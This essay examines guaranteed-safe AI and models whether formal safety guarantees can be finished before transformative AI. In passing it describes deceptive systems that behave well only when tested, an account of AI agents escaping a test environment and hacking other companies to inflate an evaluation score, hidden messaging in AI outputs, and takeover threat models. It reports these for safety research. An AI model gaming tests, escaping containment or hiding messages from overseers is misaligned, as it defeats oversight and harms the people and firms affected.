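# Guaranteed-safe AI and the deadline set by transformative AI

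## Guaranteed-safe AI and the two dates that decide its value

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of research programmes that aim to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a group of agendas that researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark had proposed separately.

Their case begins with the limits of testing. AI developers mostly judge a system's safety by trying it on many inputs and asking people to attack it. This finds failures but cannot show that none remain. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Test results also apply only to conditions that resemble the test, and a deceptive system could behave well only when it detects a test. A proof of safety, where someone can produce one, covers every case.

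Such guarantees would take years to build, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. The value of the research therefore depends on its technical merits, the date the guarantees are ready, and the date after which they would be too late.

### Three components and a power grid

Dalrymple and colleagues define a GS AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. The resulting guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computer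 runs longer.

The paper singles out several applications, including power grids. A hypothetical AI system running a grid would decide every minute how much electricity each power station should generate and how to route the current.

Its world model would contain the physics of current flow, the capacity of every line, and the ways demand and equipment can change. Engineers can assign usable probabilities to some of the uncertainty, such as how often storms bring lines down, because they have decades of records (Bayesian uncertainty). Nobody has a defensible probability for a new kind of sabotage, so the model can only list the possibilities, and the guarantee must hold for each of them (Knightian uncertainty). Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian, since an accurate and readable model of people may not be achievable. The grid model would then allow millions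 of customers to do anything within stated limits, without predicting what they do.

The safety specification might require that the grid's frequency stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, that no line carry more than its rated load, and that the yearly chance of a blackout at any hospital stay below some figure. Choosing that figure is as much a political matter as a technical one, so under the definition, specifications should reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A grid is a fairly easy example because engineers already measure most of what matters. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the specification would need to define harm, though people disagree about borderline cases, and the world model would need to predict what happens after somebody follows the advice.

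A single power line is enough to show what the verifier does. Suppose the line can carry 1,000 megawatts. The world model allows the flow to rise by at most 20 megawatts between one decision and the next. The controller's program moves at least 30 megawatts to other lines whenever the flow is above 950. The claim to prove is that the flow, if it starts at or below 970, is never above 970 at any later decision. There are two cases:

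- If the flow is now 950 or less, it can reach 970 at most by the next decision.
- If the flow is now between 950 and 970, the controller removes at least 30 and the customers add back at most 20, so the flow falls by at least 10.

Either way the next value is 970 or less, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that, so the line stays within its limit whatever the customers do.

A real controller would probably contain a large neural network, and a real grid has thousands of lines that affect one another. The proof would use the same kind of logic but might run to millions of steps, and no engineer would read it.

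### What a proof certificate settles

The answer to unreadable proofs is the *proof certificate*, a record of a proof that a small trusted program can check without trusting whoever produced it. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but the program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do this. People then need to understand that code, but not the proof or the AI system.

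An untrusted AI system could write the proof, because a flawed proof would fail the check. Rival companies or governments could also run the checker on the same certificate and reach the same verdict without trusting each other's claims.

But the certificate proves only a statement about the model. In the example above, the limit of 20 megawatts between decisions is an assumption. If a substation fails and 200 megawatts shift onto the line within a second, the line overheats even though the proof is still valid. Similarly, attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

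A formula in the paper shows how errors in the world model weaken the safety guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe, relative to the model, for n steps. Then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A grid controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 59% chance of staying safe for the year, compared with 99.86% for a single day. To guarantee 99.5% for a full year, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million. Only measurement and experience of the real grid can establish that ε is that low.

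Dalrymple and colleagues accept the limitation and propose ways to manage it. Operators could let a system run for a fixed period and then require it to pass verification again. They could also watch for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a trustworthy backup controller ready, since nobody can simply switch off the control of a live grid. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model at all by arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where others can challenge them. That seems right, but it doesn't shorten the work of writing them down.

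### When the guarantee might be ready

How long the job takes depends on the system. Engineers have written adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose environment they know well. An AI system that acts throughout the economy would need a far broader model. The *maturity date*, M, is the date on which a guarantee is complete enough to use on the systems it is meant for. There are very few published estimates of M for the most ambitious systems.

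The most detailed schedule dates from 2023. Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* explained a proposal by David "davidad" Dalrymple, who proofread their account and later became a lead author of the 2024 paper. Under the plan, AI systems just short of human-level generality would help experts assemble a formal model of the world from existing science. Representatives of many groups would negotiate a list of outcomes to avoid. Developers would then train an AI system inside the model and prove, with a stated probability, that its strategy avoids those outcomes. Dalrymple thought building the world model would be one of the largest scientific projects in history, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider.

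The roadmap had four stages and assumed that everything would go as fast as possible. Early research projects would run in the third quarter of 2023, and the first projects inside AI companies would follow in the fourth. In late 2024 or 2025, and in any case by 2028, the companies would agree to invest jointly. By 2029 an international consortium would be in place to build the system. That date marks when the main construction effort is organised, not when the system is complete, so even on this optimistic schedule M falls some unstated time after 2029.

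One commenter thought such a simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6, which would put M in the early 2080s. The commenter offered this as an intuition, without a breakdown of the work. Another reader replied that the plan called for something much coarser than a simulation of the world. Any estimate of M depends heavily on how detailed the model must be, and would be decades earlier if a rough model is enough to rule out catastrophe.

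These figures are now dated, and a later review by one of the post's two authors covers the roadmap's first two years. The political side had gone better than expected. Dalrymple had won backing from prominent scientists and about $74 million over four years as a programme director at ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's research teams. The technical side had fallen behind. The roadmap's first stage included a toy demonstration in the style of the video game *Super Mario*, but the reviewer knew of no public version and called the lack of prototypes the biggest concern. The reviewer still admired the plan but thought it would probably not happen in time.

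One cause of the difficulty, which Kolly and Segerie identified at the outset, is that the plan needs AI close to human-level generality to do much of the modelling. Its builders therefore cannot finish long before such AI exists, and if it arrives sooner than they expect, they may have very little time to use it. Progress in AI would bring forward both M and the danger that the guarantee is supposed to prevent.

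### When transformative AI might arrive

The other date is the *deadline*, T, the last date on which the guarantee could still prevent the intended harm. People usually approximate it by the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, although the opportunity may actually close earlier or later. The philosopher Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* explains that this threshold matters for planning because projects that come to fruition after it are likely to suffer serious disruption.

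Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. In a 13 November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected much faster progress. Two weeks later he hosted a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who expects a longer wait, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo also co-wrote the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

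| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
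| Patel | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil, as summarised by Patel | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, as summarised by Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 |
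| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ord, in the Forethought essay | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

Part of the spread comes from the different events in the middle column. Patel's "couple of years" and Erdil's 2040 are more than a decade apart, but the first date is for AI research and the second is for full automation. On the same event, AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil's probability is about 20% and Kokotajlo's is above 50%. According to Patel, they agreed that this was not a huge difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people mean by timelines, including the first large physical effects, the point of no return, a visible takeover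 by AI and human extinction. Someone could consistently expect some of these early and others late.

The different milestones explain only part of the gap between the forecasts, because the forecasters also disagree about timing. The survey's standard of skill is lower than Patel's, since its threshold is AI better than the 90th-percentile professional and Patel is talking about the best expert in each field. AI that met Patel's description by 2030 ought to satisfy the survey's definition soon afterwards. The survey also has conditions on price and commercial availability, and a majority of the panel must agree that the threshold has been crossed, but these seem unlikely to add twenty years.

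The panel is even more cautious than the survey's headline year suggests. The median expert gives the milestone an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and 2050 is the median arrival year only if it does. A panellist who held both views would give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

One reason to give the panel less weight than its size suggests is that it answered before the evidence that moved other forecasters in the autumn. By the time Patel wrote, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The panel's short-term predictions were also starting to look too low before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left,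 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns a feedback loop. If AI systems take over AI research, they may find ways to get more out of the same chips and data, producing better AI researchers that can repeat the process. Erdil describes the strong version as perhaps ten years of progress in six months, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Lifland and colleagues think a rapid acceleration is much more likely. The largest single influence on them was a METR report of 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused most of the increase. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic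 redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how convincing it is. The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on that estimate, although several other trends also support them.

Forecasters also change their minds quickly, even about a fixed milestone. Earlier in 2026, Ord reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. By November, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. The forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* mostly pushed their dates back during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Ord takes such disagreement as a reason to plan with a wide range of dates, and this applies to GS AI too. A guarantee that was ready in 2040 would come two years after Ord's median for transformative AI, but it would still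 come before transformative AI in a large share of the futures that Ord considers possible.

Neither M nor T is known to within a decade, and faster AI progress would bring both forward. The questions are whether M will come before T and, if it doesn't, how valuable the years of work will have been.

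## How a deadline turns gradual progress into an all-or-nothing payoff

The pessimistic view is that a guarantee finished after the deadline will have been worth very little, however much progress its builders had made beforehand. The argument has four premises:

1. A guarantee lowers the risk from dangerous AI systems only if somebody applies it to those systems.
2. An unfinished guarantee protects little.
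3. The arrival of dangerous systems sets a last date, T, on which a guarantee can still help.
4. Researchers will not finish the work by that date.

If all four are true, the research does little to reduce the risk, and a programme that is 90% complete at the deadline reduces it barely more than one that is 10% complete. This conclusion applies only to the harm that the guarantee was meant to prevent, and proof tools and verified software could still be useful for other things.

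Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, accepts some of this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the design that Ammann defends, a powerful AI system's outputs must pass through the three components before they can affect the world. The design protects nobody until a developer installs it. Ammann also concedes that researchers will have to produce formal models and specifications much faster than in the past if GS AI is to be ready in time. The premise about unfinished guarantees is more controversial. Ammann thinks partial versions could secure critical infrastructure, and *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AIs could take over an incomplete research agenda.

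The fourth premise is a forecast, so it is a matter of probability. If researchers have a 20% chance of finishing in time, the work's expected value is a fifth of what it would be if they were certain to finish. That could still be a great deal if finishing in time would prevent a catastrophe.

### Where the step comes from

A *step payoff* is full if the work is ready by the deadline and zero otherwise, while a *graded payoff* rises with each piece of progress. GS AI has a step payoff because its components are useless without each other and must all be ready by the deadline to count.

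The power-line proof shows how the components depend on each other. Without the world model's 20-megawatt limit, nobody can say how high the flow might be at the next decision, and even a very fast verifier has nothing to prove. The maturity date is therefore the date of the last component:

M = max(M_model, M_specification, M_verifier)

Suppose the verifier is ready in 2029, the specification in 2031 and the world model in 2035. Then M is 2035, and finishing the verifier two years earlier would not change it. Success is also less likely than the readiness of any one component, because all three are needed. If each has an independent 80% chance of being ready by the deadline, the chance that all three are ready is 51%.

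A deadline does more harm when the guarantees work only as a set. Imagine a ten-year programme to verify the controllers of ten power grids, one a year, with a deadline at the end of year eight. If each guarantee works by itself, the programme protects eight grids in time and achieves 80% of its aim. If the guarantees work only as a set, perhaps because a blackout in one grid would bring down the others, the programme achieves nothing by the deadline. Without the deadline, that same programme would deliver its full benefit in year ten.

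How gradual the payoff is therefore depends largely on how far the builders can divide the work. Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to broad coverage, which would make the payoff more gradual. The payoff from a single guarantee for an AI system that acts throughout the economy would be much closer to all-or-nothing.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes "anytime" mitigations, which developers can apply whenever they need them, from foundational work that may take many years but could bring greater safety benefits. The paper treats the arrival date of advanced AI as uncertain and concludes that developers need an anytime approach in case advanced AI arrives before 2030. Ammann also favours an anytime portfolio that includes GS AI. The most ambitious GS AI plans, however, are clearly foundational work.

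### What finishing earlier is worth

Let V be the value of a guarantee that is ready in time. With a step payoff, the work is worth:

- V if M ≤ T
- 0 if M > T

The *gap*, G = T − M, is the number of years to spare, and it is negative when the guarantee is late. Since nobody knows M or T, the useful quantity is the expected value:

Expected value = V × P(M ≤ T) = V × P(G ≥ 0)

In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord does this calculation for writing a book. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. GS AI would probably take longer than a book. On Ord's forecast, a guarantee that matured in 2038 would keep about half its value.

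For a fuller example, suppose there are only four possible deadlines, with made-up probabilities:

| Deadline T | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% |
| 2031 | 30% |
| 2036 | 20% |
| 2046 | 20% |

A guarantee finished in 2033 is in time only if the deadline is 2036 or 2046, so it has a 40% chance of being in time. Finishing it in 2032 leaves the chance at 40%, because no possible deadline falls between the two dates. Finishing it in 2030 raises the chance to 70%, because it would then also be in time for a 2031 deadline.

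This assumes V is the same in every scenario, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much impact is possible in it. If a timely guarantee were worth twice as much in the 2028 and 2031 scenarios, perhaps because fewer other safeguards would exist by then, finishing in 2033 would yield 25% of the available value, while finishing in 2030 would yield about 63%.

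More generally, bringing the work forward by δ years helps only in futures where the guarantee would have missed the deadline by δ or less. For a small δ, the gain is approximately:

Gain ≈ V × f(0) × δ

Here f(0) is the probability density of the gap at zero, which measures how likely the project is to finish close to the deadline. A project that will almost certainly be decades late or decades early gains almost nothing from finishing a year sooner.

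### Uncertainty smooths the step

The sudden jump from 40% to 70% is a product of allowing only four deadlines. In reality T could fall in any month, and so could M. Suppose instead that the gap has a normal distribution with a mean of −3 years, so that the guarantee will probably be late. The chance of being in time then depends on the standard deviation:

| Work brought forward by | Standard deviation of 5 years | Standard deviation of 1 year |
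|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 34% | 2.3% |
| 2 years | 42% | 16% |
| 3 years | 50% | 50% |

With a standard deviation of five years, each year of acceleration adds 7 or 8 percentage points to the chance of finishing before the deadline, and a single month adds more than half a point. The expected payoff now rises gradually, so even a small speedup has some expected benefit.

With a standard deviation of one year, the first year of acceleration adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of meeting the deadline, the second about 14 and the third about 34. A small contributor would achieve almost nothing alone, but an effort large enough to save three years would be very valuable. Funders who are confident that the project will be three years late should therefore either fund a very large effort or put their money elsewhere.

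Uncertainty raises this project's chance of success only because the project is expected to finish late. If the mean gap were +3 years, the wider distribution would *lower* that chance from 99.9% to 73%. Uncertainty also smooths only the expected payoff. In any actual future with a step payoff, the guarantee is worth either V or nothing, and with the wide distribution and no acceleration there is still a 73% chance that it is worth nothing.

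### When AI progress moves both dates

These calculations require the distribution of the gap. A forecast of T alone is not enough, because AI progress also changes M. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write formal models, to suggest corrections, and to find counterexamples that expose omissions in a specification, much as coding assistants already help programmers.

Suppose that faster AI progress brings the deadline forward by *a* years and the maturity date forward by *k* × *a* years. The gap then changes by (*k* − 1) × *a*. Take a guarantee due in 2038 with a deadline of 2036, so that it is two years late, and suppose that a surge in AI progress moves the deadline to 2031:

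- If *k* = 0, because humans do all the work at their usual pace, the guarantee still matures in 2038 and is now seven years late.
- If *k* = 1, it matures in 2033 and is still two years late.
- If *k* = 1.5, it matures in mid-2030, about six months early.

News of faster AI progress could therefore be bad or good for GS AI. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, is pessimistic. He thinks AI will help with theorem proving, but that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. If solving those requires superintelligent AI, the help would come too late. A commenter on Ammann's post similarly complained that most of the proposals only work with AIs so good that the plan would be irrelevant.

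If they are right, M comes shortly after T, whenever T comes. In the example with four possible deadlines, a guarantee that always matures a year after the deadline is never in time, even if the deadline is 2046, while one that always matures six months before the deadline is always in time. The forecast of T is the same in both cases.

The link between the dates also affects how much comfort a wide forecast can give. If T and M have standard deviations σ_T and σ_M and correlation ρ, the variance of the gap is:

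σ_G² = σ_T² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Tσ_M

Suppose the guarantee is expected three years after transformative AI, and both dates are normally distributed with standard deviations of five years. If the dates are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 7 years, and the guarantee has a 34% chance of being in time. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the gap falls to about 2.2 years and the chance to 9%. A guarantee due in 2040 seems to have a reasonable chance of being in time on Ord's broad forecast, but if it depends on help from AI, it would be delayed in the same futures where transformative AI comes late.

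### A late guarantee may keep some of its value

The step formula implies that a guarantee completed one day after the deadline is worthless. That is a strong assumption, and it is easy to relax. *Residual value* is what a guarantee is still worth when it matures after the deadline. A simple way to represent it is to let the value halve with every *h* years of lateness:

Value = V × 2^(−(M − T)/*h*) if M > T

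A guarantee that is one year late keeps 87% of its value if the half-life is five years, but only 6% if the half-life is three months. As the half-life *h* approaches zero, the formula becomes the all-or-nothing step. Designers of real-time computer systems, including missile defence systems, generalise deadlines in the same way. They plot a task's value against its completion time, and a conventional deadline is the special case where the curve drops straight to zero.

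The half-life makes a large difference to the example with four deadlines. The table shows the expected value as a share of V:

| Maturity date | Step payoff | Half-life of 3 months | Half-life of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 40% | 40% | 78% |
| 2032 | 40% | 42% | 83% |
| 2030 | 70% | 70% | 93% |

With the longer half-life, the 2033 guarantee keeps most of its value even though it has a 60% chance of being late. Having the guarantee in 2032 instead of 2033 adds more than 5 percentage points, compared with nothing under a step payoff. With the shorter half-life, the results are almost the same as for the step, so the step can be defended without claiming that the value disappears overnight.

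The right value of *h* depends on the state of the world after T. It would be close to zero if a misaligned AI system had already taken control, and could be many years if people were still building new systems that needed guarantees. The formula gives credit for a late guarantee only if it is complete, so the objection that half a guarantee protects nobody remains.

### Published models of research racing a deadline

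The closest published models are about AI safety research in general, but they show which assumptions make the payoff all-or-nothing. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) and *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) examine when to work or spend on safety if nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both the danger of AI development and the delay to it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines how long people should wait before launching superintelligence.

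| Model | Deadline | Effect of more safety work | Effect of AI progress on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Unknown date that the work cannot change | Raises the chance of a solution, with diminishing returns | Work is more relevant when AI is near |
| Cook and Corlouer | Unknown date that spending cannot change | Moves the chance of success up an S-shaped curve | None by default |
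| Gan | Fixed limit on delay | Lowers the danger steadily, but must reach a required level | None in the main scenario |
| Bostrom | Decision-makers choose the launch date | Lowers the risk gradually | Safety work is fastest just after AGI becomes available |

Cook and Corlouer come nearest to the step formula. In a simplified version of their model, the chance of success is:

∫ p(t) × 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(R(t) − R₀))) dt

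Here p(t) is the probability density of artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving at time t, and R(t) is the stock of research by then. R₀ is the stock that gives an even chance of success, and *l* sets the steepness of the curve. If R₀ is 1 and the research is 10% short of it when AGI arrives, the chance of success is 27% when *l* is 10 and below 0.01% when *l* is 100. As *l* increases further, the curve approaches a step at R₀, and the integral approaches P(M ≤ T), where M is the date on which R(t) reaches R₀.

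Cook and Corlouer's own inputs give a much gentler curve. Ten times the starting budget roughly doubles the discounted chance of success, from 32% to 67%, and a tenth of the budget reduces it to 9%. If funders learn the date a year ahead and can spend a fifth of their money in that year, their expected success rises by 56%. But the inputs are rough guesses, and Cook says some of them took only five minutes. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommended spending never exceeds 5% of the money a year, even if AGI is coming soon, while Cook and Corlouer's recommendations go up to 35%.

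The more serious problem for GS AI is that Cook and Corlouer treat safety research and AI capabilities as independent. They acknowledge this assumption and doubt that it has a large effect overall. That may be reasonable for safety research in general, but GS AI plans to use AI for much of its modelling, so whether it finishes in time could depend on advances in AI capabilities.

Cotton-Barratt treats a problem as either solved or not, but the expected value of work on it still varies by degree. The value of a little extra work is the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows within a factor of ten or a hundred how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt argues, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same amount to that chance, so extra work does more good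 when the total is small. An early deadline leaves others less time to contribute, so early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability alone suggests. With median guesses from a handful of colleagues, extra work on AI arriving within 20 years was about three times as valuable as work on AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. In a second version of the model, where work today attracts more work later, work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

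The same reasoning applies to the disagreement over whether Dalrymple's world model would take 6 years or 60. Suppose the time required is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 6 and 60 years, and the builders work at a constant rate. They have a 30% chance of finishing within 12 years and a 60% chance within 24. A thirteenth year adds 3.5 percentage points and a twenty-fifth adds only 1.8, so extra work is worth more when the deadline is earlier. But if the deadline is five years away, the chance is zero and one more month of work adds nothing. Cotton-Barratt's argument for favouring early scenarios fails if the job takes a minimum amount of time and the deadline comes well before that.

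In Gan's model the step comes from a regulator's promise. The regulator wants to keep the monthly danger of catastrophe below a ceiling, and also to delay AI development by no more than 12 months, in case a rival catches up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the total available is 30. In Gan's main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, research reduces the logarithm of the danger by at most 0.236 a month, so the minimum time is:

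ln(57) / 0.236 ≈ 17 months

That fits within the deadline. But if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum is about 34 months and no policy can keep both promises. The same is true whenever productivity is below 57% of what Gan assumes.

But a lab that missed the ceiling by one halving would still have made its final model about 28 times less dangerous than it would have been with no safety research. A regulator could create the same kind of threshold for GS AI by rejecting any guarantee below a fixed standard, even if weaker guarantees reduced the risk.

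Other models have no threshold. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the value of slowing AI research is how much each additional month lowers the total danger. The extra time lets safety knowledge build up, but it also prolongs exposure to AI systems that are already dangerous, so the value of a month can be negative.

The main difference between Bostrom's model and the four-premise argument is that people choose the launch date in Bostrom's model. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop theory, so progress is moderate. Once they have AGI to study, and perhaps to help them, Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about another year. The best pause before launch is often between a few months and a few years. If GS AI followed the same pattern, much of the work would happen after AGI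 became available, and a guarantee finished a year after that could still be ready before launch.

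## Which event is the deadline, and whether it can be postponed

Whether a safety guarantee arrives in time can depend on which event counts as the deadline, T. A guarantee that is ready a year after AGI arrives would miss a deadline set by AGI's arrival, but it may still come before the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Governments or companies may also be able to delay some of these events.

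### Four candidate deadlines

People who write about AI timelines use at least four events as the deadline:

- The first automated AI researchers, which could speed up all later progress.
- Broad economic transformation. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI: software that would make the world economy's growth rate ten times higher if people used it wherever it was profitable.
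- Superintelligence, because people might be unable to stop a misaligned one.
- A point of no return, after which human choices can do little to reduce the risk.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026, shows how far apart these events can be. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give some of the scenario's dates alongside an interview with Kokotajlo. His median forecast for the full automation of AI research was then the end of 2028. The table compares these dates with a guarantee that matures at the start of 2035.

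| Deadline | Date | The guarantee is |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | Six years late |
| Economic growth of about 85% a year | 2032–33 | About two years late |
| Superintelligence | 2040 | At least five years early |

Each row gives the right deadline for a different harm. A guarantee finished in 2035 would be too late to stop the first automated researchers from tampering with their successors, but it would arrive years before superintelligence.

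The point of no return is harder to date. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines it as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could be years before anyone deploys superhuman AI or economic growth takes off. Kokotajlo gives three examples, and each would cause a different problem for GS AI:

- A company has a superhuman AI system that it keeps isolated and cannot align. Competitors will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. A guarantee finished at this stage would help only if the competitors installed it too.
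- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. A guarantee could be technically complete, but no law would require it.
- AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that companies and governments cannot take the risk seriously. This would hurt the safety specification most, since Dalrymple and colleagues want society to deliberate over it.

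In the first two cases, the guarantee has to be ready well before the dangerous event, because people need time to adopt it. If regulators need two years to make a guarantee compulsory, a guarantee for systems that arrive in 2032 has to be ready by 2030.

The point of no return is the closest match to T, the last date on which the guarantee could still prevent the harm. The other three events are stand-ins that are easier to observe. But Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and may already have begun to. In that case any single date is an approximation, and a half-life describes the loss of value better than a sudden drop does.

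Economic transformation seems the least reliable stand-in. In the essay on GDP, Kokotajlo argues that an AI takeover might happen before growth accelerates at all. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates a 25% chance that the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them is under three years, and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Very capable systems could therefore exist for years before the economic statistics changed much. Slow adoption would, however, leave more time to produce a guarantee for a power grid's controller, because the controller can do no harm until a grid operator installs it.

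### The band of systems that GS AI targets

Ammann describes GS AI as targeting systems that are more capable than those that would significantly help rogue actors cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

Systems in the band might manipulate the people who talk to them, copy themselves onto other computers, or carry out AI research on their own. Ammann thinks current safety methods are probably inadequate for these systems. The upper limit makes sense because a world model can include only known physics, so the guarantee would not cover harm that relied on a new discovery.

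GS AI is a way to contain such systems without trying to change their goals. Ammann would guard against hidden messages in an AI system's answers by requiring one proof that a proposed solution is correct and another that it is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so it could pass on at most one bit of information.

Critics doubt that this covers much of the band. One asked how anybody could write a sound model of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would be left if the plan allowed only tasks with provably unique answers. Ammann concedes that GS AI suits power grids and supply chains much better than chatbots. So even a timely guarantee may leave many systems in the band uncovered.

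For the systems it does cover, the deadline is the end of the band. Call the start of the band B₁ and its end B₂. A guarantee that matures before B₁ covers the whole band, and one that matures after B₂ misses it. In between, the share of the band that it covers is:

(B₂ − M) / (B₂ − B₁)

If the band runs from 2029 to 2033 and the guarantee is ready in 2031, people face dangerous systems without it for the first two years, which is half the band.

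The length of the band depends on the speed of AI progress. Suppose it spans as much progress as AI developers used to make in three years. If progress runs at twice the historical pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic in November, the band would last 18 months. At the pace of Erdil's strong feedback loop, which fits ten years of progress into six months, it would last about eight weeks. Three years is only an illustration, but an older forecast had a transition of similar length. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

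A short band is especially bad if builders need help from systems inside the band to finish the guarantee. If they need a year of that help, the guarantee covers two-thirds of a three-year band, one-third of an 18-month band and none of an eight-week band. Several proposals from 2026 aim to slow AI progress, which would lengthen the band.

### Proposals to pace AI development

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma arises because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals.

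A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatories. A few days later Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let developers "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking to prepare the tools, not for an immediate slowdown. The statement therefore does not change T, but it makes a later postponement more feasible.

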